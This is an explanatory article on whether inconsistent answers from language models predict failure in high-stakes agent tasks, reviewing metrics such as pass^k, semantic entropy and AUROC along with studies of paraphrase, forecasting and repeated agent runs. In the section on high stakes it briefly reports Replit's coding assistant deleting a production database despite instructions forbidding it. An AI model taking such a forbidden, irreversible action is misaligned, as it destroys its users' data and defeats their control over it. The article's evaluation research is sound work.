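# Does inconsistency across prompts predict unreliability in high-stakes AI agent tasks?

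## What counts as inconsistency and what counts as unreliability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may give different answers when a question is repeated or reworded. Companies now also use these models as agents, which work through a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, databases, email or a code shell, so their mistakes have effects outside the conversation. If a cheap consistency test could predict how often an agent will fail, a company could run it before giving the agent access to anything that matters.

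OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, has been tested for both inconsistency across prompts and unreliability in agent tasks. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,129 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, each in several wordings that asked for the same thing. On 33.8% of the questions, its answers earned at least two different grades out of "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o act as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop, where it could cancel orders, exchange goods and refund returns. It completed about 61% of the tasks on a single attempt, but the chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. These results don't show whether inconsistency predicts unreliability, because one model may do badly on both tests for unrelated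 reasons. The answer also depends on what "inconsistent" and "unreliable" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses.

### Consistency across repeats, wordings and actions

A run is one complete attempt by a model or agent at a question or task. Repeat consistency is how often a model gives the same answer, or reaches the same outcome, when it gets the same input again. Paraphrase consistency is how often the answer stays the same when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning.

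A model's answers usually vary more when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two under identical conditions in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, using four models, seven wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 pairings of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than answers to the same wording. The largest contrast they describe is for Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. There, 17.2% of pairs of answers to different wordings differed in correctness, compared with 6.6% of pairs from the same wording. An evaluator who only repeats one prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how consistent the model is for users who phrase the same question differently.

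Paraphrase tests also have a weakness, since a careless rewording changes the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, discarded those too close to the original, and checked the rest with both GPT-4.1-mini and a separate model that tests whether two sentences imply each other. Human annotators agreed with the result on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. With several paraphrases per question, even a small share of faulty ones can produce some apparent inconsistency, though a stricter check left the study's conclusions unchanged.

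Some rewordings also test logical reasoning. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote logic questions using double negations and contrapositives ("if A then B" becomes "if not B then not A"). GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but stayed consistent across all versions in only 60.3% of cases. Switching to the passive voice was the easiest change for most models. A model that gets a contrapositive wrong has made a logical error, so a low score on this kind of test mixes sensitivity to wording with weak reasoning.

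Agents can also be assessed for trajectory consistency, the extent to which an agent takes the same actions in the same order across runs of one task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) treats a run as a sequence of tool calls and separates the names of the tools from the arguments the agent passes to them. Compared by tool name alone, two runs that call the refund tool at the same step look identical even if one refunds $20 and the other $200.

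The survey in *GraphACM* (2026) shows that measures of trajectory consistency also differ in strictness. If one run looks up the order, then the customer, then issues the refund, while another looks up the customer first, a strict measure might count the two runs as inconsistent and a looser one might not.

- Counting distinct sequences gives two, the same count as for two runs with nothing in common.
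- Comparing which actions occurred, and how often, finds no difference at all.
- Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Here it is two edits over three steps, for a similarity of one third.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use two trajectory scores. The first captures the order of actions and is 1 minus the average edit distance between pairs of runs, with each distance divided by the length of the longer run. The second captures the mix of actions and is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two frequency distributions differ. A low trajectory score is not necessarily a fault, since both of the runs above may end in the correct refund. A high score on one task is also weak evidence about behavior on other tasks. An agent can act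 consistently within a task and still lack a coherent strategy across tasks, according to *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026).

### Where the variation comes from

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may guess differently each time, but it can also be consistent if it usually abstains. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Meta's LLaMA-3.1 8B got only 0.9% of SimpleQA questions right, yet just 4.2% of its question sets contained conflicting grades, because it nearly always declined to answer. Qwen-3 1.7B got 1.1% right, but 47.2% of its sets contained conflicting grades. Since so few of its answers were correct, most of those conflicts must be between a wrong answer and no answer. The two models differ so much in consistency because LLaMA abstains more readily.

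A model sometimes has the knowledge it needs but fails to retrieve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) separates errors that reflect missing or outdated knowledge from cases in which a model answers the original question correctly but fails on an equivalent paraphrase. It treats these paraphrase failures as a practical signal of unstable knowledge, while acknowledging that it is hard to determine whether a model "knows" a fact. The inference is weakest when the model could easily have guessed the correct answer, as with a yes-or-no question.

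Ambiguous wording produces variation even in a capable model. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues found that if the instructions did not name the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might choose differently from run to run, leaving the shop's database in a different state. They rewrote instructions and reran tasks until only one outcome was possible. Engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had the same problem with a classifier that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. When it allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the cause was usually an underspecified policy or prompt.

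Random sampling also causes variation between runs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one. When a setting called temperature is above zero, the software picks at random, favoring likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, so part of the variation between runs comes from the customer's side of the conversation.

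Faghih and colleagues saw correctness change in 0.2% to 4.9% of repeated greedy runs, although greedy decoding should make repeated runs identical. Computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of addition can slightly change the sum. That order depends on how the server groups requests and which earlier results it has stored.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect of caching. Agents call a model many times with almost the same text, and servers save money by reusing the calculations for the unchanged part. The study ran 80 multi-turn tool-use episodes with greedy decoding, a fixed seed and one request at a time. Without caching, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. With caching, the agent's path differed from the path without caching in 37.4% of episodes for Qwen2.5-7B at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% for a compressed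 four-bit version of the model.

Those percentages count any difference in the text, even one that doesn't affect the answer. On 500 school mathematics problems at four-bit precision, the cached and recomputed responses differed 45.4% of the time, but only 12 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One set of responses had 459 correct answers and the other had 453, a gap that chance could easily produce. We cannot tell from the agent episodes whether caching affects success, because the models solved fewer than one in five of them. Tokens changed almost entirely where the model's top two choices had nearly equal scores. At four-bit precision, 2 of the 3 tokens whose raw score led the runner-up's by less than 0.01 changed, and none of the 8,038 with a lead above 3 did.

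Among the causes of inconsistency, missing and hard-to-reach knowledge clearly concern the model's competence. Ambiguity is mainly the fault of whoever wrote the request, although a competent agent would notice the missing payment method and ask about it. Sampling and rounding are properties of the serving software, but they seldom change a final answer unless the model already gave another answer a substantial probability, so a changed answer usually indicates that the model was uncertain. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will give that answer consistently, even if it is wrong.

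### High stakes and failure

A high-stakes task is one in which at least one action is irreversible or hard to undo, such as deleting a database, sending money or making a purchase. Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time, but one misnames folders when it fails and the other permanently deletes shared documents. They also cite a real case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds are the most common rule violations, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the same group's results. Stakes also depend on supervision, since a person who reviews each refund before payment can catch a bad one.

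Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use "reliability" for whether a model consistently produces correct outputs. An inconsistent model is then unreliable by definition, which leaves nothing to predict. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents, which lack a settled notion of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions. For the question to be empirical, unreliability has to mean how often an agent's attempts end in the wrong outcome, with extra weight on irreversible outcomes.

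### The formulas

The agreement score is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven of ten runs answer 1947, two answer 1948 and one answers 1950, the score is 0.7. For k runs f₁ to f_k on a task x, it is the maximum over answers a of (number of runs with f_i(x) = a) / k. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the score can be computed before anyone knows the truth, but it can also be 1.0 when every run gives the same wrong answer. The score is noisy when there are few runs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, derives a worst-case margin, at 95% confidence, of 0.43 for ten runs and 0.78 for three, too wide to be useful.

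If graders know which runs succeeded, two other measures are available. Let p be the chance that a single run of a task succeeds, and suppose runs are independent.

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds: 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the chance that all k succeed: p^k.

With n recorded runs of a task and c successes, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They then average each estimate over tasks. One failure in six runs lowers a task's estimated pass^4 to 5/15, or one third.

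pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt and discard the others. It is little comfort when the first attempt sends the money. The gap between the two remains wide for recent agents: in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.542 on pass@3 and 0.312 on pass^3 over 48 tasks.

Outcome consistency, from Rabanser and colleagues, measures only whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, in success or failure. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score, 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Their example is an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests, so p is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task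 with mixed outcomes. Princeton has since corrected it, so outcome-consistency figures from the first preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

At p = 0.9, pass^8 is 0.43 and outcome consistency is 0.64. Outcome consistency is also 0.64 at p = 0.1, because an agent that fails 90% of the time is as predictable as one that succeeds 90% of the time. On 18 tasks of another type in *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash scored zero on both pass@3 and pass^3, so every run failed and its outcomes were perfectly consistent.

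Paraphrase consistency has corresponding measures. Faghih and colleagues vary the wording instead of repeating runs, and measure whether at least one of k wordings succeeds (Access@k) or all of them do (Reliable@k). Kelly and colleagues combine repeats with variants in "family pass^4", which requires success on four runs of each of four closely related prompts, sixteen runs in all. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. That ratio can stay near 1 even when many results change with the wording. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.4% across wordings of the SimpleQA questions and 38.3% on the originals, a ratio of about 0.98, yet 29.7% of its question sets contained conflicting grades. The ratio stayed high because correct answers lost on some questions were largely offset by correct answers gained on others.

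### What an average success rate hides

The table compares hypothetical agents that each handle ten kinds of task. Some fail equally often on every kind, while others fail only on particular kinds.

| Success rate on each task | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 1 on nine, 0 on one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
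| 0.1 on all ten | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 0 on nine, 1 on one | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The agents in the top two rows have the same average but call for different precautions. If failures are spread evenly across tasks, any refund may go wrong, but running a task several times will often reveal the problem. If the failures all occur on one kind of task, a company can stop using the agent for that kind once someone has identified it. Running tasks several times will not help identify it, because repeated runs all give the same result.

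Real models lie between these extremes. GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench retail tasks was about 25%. It would have been 2% if the model had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always solved 61% of the tasks and never the rest. Failures were more concentrated in the best five models tested by Kelly and colleagues, which answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly. Even with a 98% chance on every attempt, a model would get all sixteen runs of a family right only 72% of the time. These models did so 85.8% of the time on average, so their errors must cluster in certain families of prompts.

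Which model is better can depend on how successes are distributed across wordings. On a tool-calling benchmark, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal average success. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 6.8 points behind when one success was enough. A company choosing an agent for refunds would want the comparison that requires all five to succeed.

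### Scoring a warning signal

Researchers commonly use AUROC to measure how well inconsistency predicts failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher inconsistency score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In an example with five tasks, disagreement (1 minus the agreement score) serves as the warning of failure. Two tasks failed, with disagreement of 0.5 and 0.1, and three succeeded, with 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The failure at 0.5 ranks above all three successes, but the failure at 0.1 ranks above only the success at 0. Four of the six pairs of one failure and one success are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. The failure at 0.1 lowers the AUROC because its runs nearly all agreed but were wrong. Mehta reports values between 0.62 and 0.78 for agents that answer questions by searching documents.

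### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of consistency often run together claims of very different reach.

The *item claim* is that inconsistency on an item predicts error on that item. If a model gives three different years for the same battle, any one of those years is probably wrong.

The *task claim* is that disagreement between runs of an agent task predicts failure on that task. Under this claim, if five trial runs of a refund request end in different decisions, a company should not trust the decision from a sixth run.

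The *transfer claim* is that a model's inconsistency on simple questions predicts its failure rate as an agent. GPT-4o's 33.8% on trivia is a warning about the shop only if this claim is true.

Someone testing the item claim or the task claim can work with one model and many questions or tasks. The main problem is that hard tasks tend to produce both variation and failure, so a fair test has to compare tasks that are about equally hard. Testing the transfer claim requires comparing models, so each model is a single data point, however many questions it answers, and even a large study covers perhaps twenty models. Differences in general ability can also confound the comparison. Among the Qwen-3 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, the larger ones were both more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases. If larger models are also better agents, consistency and agent success will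 rise together even if consistency adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how well inconsistency predicts unreliability. Some consider it a useful warning of failure, since a model without a firm answer tends to give different ones. Others object that checking for inconsistency misses errors that a model makes every time. Rabanser and colleagues, who score agents on twelve metrics, argue that reliability has several parts and that evaluators must measure each directly.

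## The view that inconsistency signals error: evidence from factual questions

The case for treating inconsistency as a warning starts with the fact that when a question has one correct answer, incompatible answers to it cannot all be right. If a model answers such a question ten times and its most common answer appears four times, at least six of those runs are wrong. The agreement score, meaning the share of runs that give the most common answer, is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct runs.

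The limit only helps when agreement is low, so the argument also needs a claim about how models work. If a fact appears in thousands of training documents, a model should put nearly all its probability on the right answer, and so give that answer across rewordings and repeated samples. If the fact is rare, several answers may have similar probabilities, and resampling or changing a word in the question can change the answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it.

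Models seem to be less stable where their knowledge is thin. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes tests of seven models, all of which accepted misinformation under pressure more readily on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation. This supports the view only loosely, because the models are old (they include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the prompts applied pressure, whereas a consistency test only repeats or rewords a question.

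If a model answers consistently when it knows the answer, then inconsistent answers show that it doesn't know. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model may have learned a popular misconception, and the best-known advocates of the method acknowledge this. They claim that a large share of errors are guesses, and that guesses vary.

### Scoring disagreement by meaning

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) turned this argument into a widely used test. The test is designed to detect confabulations, which the paper defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Counting distinct strings would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures only variation in meaning,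 and is calculated in three steps.

1. *Sampling.* The software puts the same question to the model ten times at temperature 1, which leaves plenty of room for variation. It also takes one answer at a temperature of 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and this is the answer that graders mark right or wrong.
2. *Grouping.* A second language model (GPT-3.5 in most of the experiments) judges whether one answer implies another, given the question. Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other. The software compares every new answer with one member of each existing group and opens a new group if none matches.
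3. *Scoring.* Each group c gets a probability P(c), and the score is the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ P(c) ln P(c). P(c) can come from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group. If the provider hides those, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 at the time, the share of the ten answers that fall in the group works about as well.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein, but the model sometimes named a different mutant, KRAS G12D. Suppose that of ten sampled answers, six name G12C in various wordings, three name G12D and one names another protein, EGFR.

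| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) if no two did. Counting exact wordings would give 2.30 if no two sentences were worded identically, even if all of them named G12C. Entropy also distinguishes splits with the same agreement score. Agreement is 0.6 for both a split of six and four and a split of six, one, one, one and one, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first and 1.23 for the second. A high entropy doesn't identify the right answer, so a user would have to set a threshold above which the system declines to answer or looks the matter up.

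The method can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The second answer implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### Detection figures then and now

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. Asking the model for the probability that its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. The classifier did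 even worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

The researchers also applied the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. The software split each biography into factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Regenerating whole paragraphs would not work, because a new version might discuss the person's career when the first discussed family. On 150 claims the researchers had checked by hand, semantic entropy again found false claims better than asking the model directly.

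In one respect, the figure of 0.790 understates how well the method finds confabulations, because the errors it had to find included some that the model made every time. But the test conditions also favored the method. Several of the question sets come with a passage that contains the answer, and the researchers withheld it because the models were otherwise too accurate to study. A model is more likely to guess without the passage, so a company that supplies its model with the right documents should expect a different mix of errors.

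Results since then have been mixed. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested three newer small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. Semantic entropy scored 0.75–0.88 on trivia, 0.72–0.78 on biology questions, and 0.65–0.70 on medical questions. For Llama on trivia, it scored 0.88, far above the 0.66 from using the probability of a single answer. On the medical questions, which Llama answered correctly only 22% of the time, both methods scored 0.69, so the extra sampling did not help.

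Sampling ten answers also takes a lot of compute, and researchers have tried to avoid it. Semantic entropy probes estimate the entropy from the model's internal state while it writes one answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) says they maintain detection quality with less compute. The results for Llama in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* are less favorable. The probe scored 0.72 on trivia, 0.16 below full sampling, and 0.63 on medical questions, 0.06 below full sampling.

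The lowest figures come from *BEACON* (2026), where semantic entropy alone scored 0.595. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that samples several responses and looks for contradictions between them, scored 0.579. A detector that combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825. This comparison may overstate the combined detector's advantage, because its developers reported its best run and used approximations of SelfCheckGPT. Still, 0.595 is far enough below 0.790 to show that the usefulness of semantic entropy depends heavily on the questions.

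Much of that dependence probably comes from how often the errors vary. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that tested varying and repeated errors separately. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the model's fifteen samples varied, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when every sample repeated the same wrong answer. The share of errors that repeat differs widely between tasks. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), all samples shared one meaning in 39% of the wrong answers on a set of ambiguous questions and in 99% of those on summaries of financial documents. So inconsistency is a good signal of error when the model is guessing, and a single AUROC for "hallucinations" mostly reflects how many of them were guesses.

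### Agreement in stronger models

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement was less informative for more capable models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put difficult questions to the models 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. Ding compared the agreement score on each question with whether the most common answer was right, using Spearman correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they match.

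On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the correlations ran from 0.31 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, they ran from 0.20 to 0.38. All were positive but too weak for a company to accept an answer on agreement alone. The lower correlations on GPQA make sense, since two blind guesses match far more often among four options than among a thousand. Ding also found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for options in certain positions.

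GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks. It was more consistent on GPQA than GPT-4.1 mini, with average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82, but its majority answers were right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed prompts and model versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent and the two models were equally accurate, but the gap in correlation was now small enough to be due to chance. An exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, also found high agreement on wrong answers.

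Agreement predicted correctness only weakly in Ding's data, but the model's own confidence ratings did no better. On 50 GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the confidence the model stated in words, and 0.19 for its estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be noise.

Many newer models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which leads to fewer errors but makes each one less likely to show up as disagreement. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models in which a user can switch reasoning on or off while everything else about the model stays the same. Across five benchmarks, reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's eight samples were right from 37% to 14%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, however, the chance that two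 wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and it rose in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question usually changes the answer more than repeating it does, so rewording might expose gaps in knowledge that resampling misses. Early work mainly showed that wording matters. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that express the same facts in several ways, and found that the models of the time often completed them inconsistently. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, could substantially change a model's accuracy.

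The item claim also requires the unstable answers to be the wrong ones, and early evidence for this was weak. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reports that Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA in 2023. TruthfulQA is a hard test of the claim because it targets misconceptions, which a model may have learned so thoroughly that it repeats them consistently.

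*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) helps explain that result. It tested 16 older open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, varying the prompts by shuffling the answer options or worked examples, or by paraphrasing the text. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, accuracy barely changed between prompts, yet models often changed their answers on more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, most errors stayed the same across prompts. Accuracy was around 25% to 30% on both sets, but only 15% to 20% of answers were both correct and stable. Some answers that a standard benchmark counts as correct are therefore lucky, as the argument predicts.

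The same experiment shows why consistency can't replace accuracy when comparing models. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct each got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right. Changing the prompt changed Llama 2's answer on about 60% of questions and Llama 3's on 31%. An evaluator who saw only the consistency figures would think Llama 3 was much more accurate.

Ganesh and colleagues go further and conclude that methods for detecting hallucinations detect consistency and not correctness. They tested whether the averages of four detection scores, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, differed between correct and incorrect answers across the 16 models. None of the four differences was statistically significant on TruthfulQA, but three were on Med-HALT and three were on a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia. The scores separated stable from unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, so they do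 track consistency more closely, but "not correctness" is too strong when they also separated correct from incorrect answers in 6 of 12. Averaging also removes most of the detail and may understate how well the scores work on single questions, as the researchers acknowledge. Their results fit the simpler view that inconsistency signals error when a model is guessing but is of little use for detecting errors when it has learned something false.

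The paraphrase results of Faghih and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many failures this kind of test misses for a stronger model. GPT-4.1 answered about 37% of reworded SimpleQA questions correctly, and its grades conflicted across wordings on about 30% of questions. At most 37% of questions could have been right in every wording, so at least 33% got the same failing grade every time. Those questions account for more than half of the model's failed answers. This somewhat overstates what the method misses, because some of these failures were harmless refusals to answer, and comparing the answers themselves would reveal others, such as two different wrong dates that were both graded "incorrect".

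### Chatbots on different days

Ordinary users can also get different answers by asking on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) gives the first results. Staff marked the repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five marking criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and across wordings.

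Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only "a handful of cases". In one of them, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. The other weaknesses it describes were that chatbots presented outdated information as current and treated rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could make either mistake in the same way every day, and a consistency check would then miss it.

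Full Fact's exercise is valuable because it covers the products people actually use, but it provides little evidence on whether unstable answers predict errors. It was not designed to measure this, and 22 questions would be too few. Answers can also change between days for reasons other than a gap in the model's knowledge, such as a chatbot update or a web search that returns different pages. Ganesh and colleagues observed a similar effect of retrieval in a controlled setting. Letting models consult Wikipedia improved accuracy, but rewording a question often retrieved a different document, which made some answers less stable.

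### Forecasts, where nobody has the answer key

Consistency can be measured without knowing the right answers, so it is most useful when those answers don't exist yet. This is the case in forecasting, where a prediction about 2028 can't be graded until 2028. Paleka and colleagues tested whether a consistency score computed without any outcomes would rank forecasters by accuracy. The forecasters were eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

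Researchers built groups of logically related questions and checked the model's probabilities against ten rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. Under the conditional rule, a model that gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a new law a 40% chance of passing if that party wins, should put the chance of both happening at 20%.

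The researchers measured the size of a violation by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The study uses a market whose prices move as the trader buys. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)), which is 0 when a and b add up to 1. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.6, it is about 0.01, the level at which the researchers counted a check as failed. A second score, which they call frequentist, measures how many standard deviations the forecasts lie from a consistent set.

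Accuracy was measured on questions that had since resolved, 242 from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles. The measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency and Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

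| Check | Prediction sites, profit | Prediction sites, frequentist | News, profit | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The combined correlations are substantial and are the best evidence here that consistency can rank models. But the checks differ widely in how well they predict accuracy, and the simplest ones do poorly on the news questions. Paraphrase consistency was nearly uninformative there, and forecasters that contradicted themselves more on opposites were, if anything, more accurate. The conditional rule may do better because passing it takes some understanding of how events depend on each other. The 0.92 figure is likely an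 overestimate, though, because this rule was the best of ten tried on a small group of models.

Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to differences in general ability. They found that Brier scores also correlated with error rates on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, at 0.55 for the prediction-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined profit score's correlations are only 0.07 and 0.11 higher. With so few forecasters, the study can't show whether consistency adds information beyond general ability.

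Making a forecaster more consistent also did not make it more accurate. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts on related questions to remove the trader's profit. The adjusted forecasts violated the targeted rules less often, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or come closer to what happened. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass the paraphrase and opposites checks perfectly, even though its answers contain no information about the outcomes. A consistency score is therefore most informative when nobody has trained or adjusted the model to do well on it.

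Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will eventually test the idea over a longer horizon. Even a good result would apply only to forecasts. The studies of trivia and exam questions compare a model's inconsistency with its errors on the same questions, so they bear on the item claim but don't test the transfer claim. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* also scores answers to simple prompts. None of this work checked whether the models that contradicted themselves also made errors in agent tasks, such as issuing the wrong refund or deleting the wrong file.

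## The same view applied to agents: disagreement between runs and task failure

Repeated runs of an agent can differ in their actions as well as in their answers. If inconsistency signals uncertainty in agents as it does on trivia questions, an agent that knows how to do a task should act more consistently across runs than one that is guessing. This reasoning is weaker for actions than for answers, since different sequences of actions can lead to the right result. Several studies from 2026 ran agents repeatedly and checked whether they failed more often on tasks where their runs disagreed.

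### Repeated searches for the same answer

Mehta gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The agent could search for document titles, retrieve a document's text and submit an answer. For each question, two of the ten available paragraphs held the necessary facts. Each model attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta counted the distinct sequences of actions in each set of ten runs.

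| Model | Accuracy | Average distinct sequences | Accuracy with 2 or fewer | Accuracy with 4 or more | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

All four models were much more accurate on questions where their runs took similar routes. GPT-4o showed a comparable gap of 36 points on a separate set of 100 questions.

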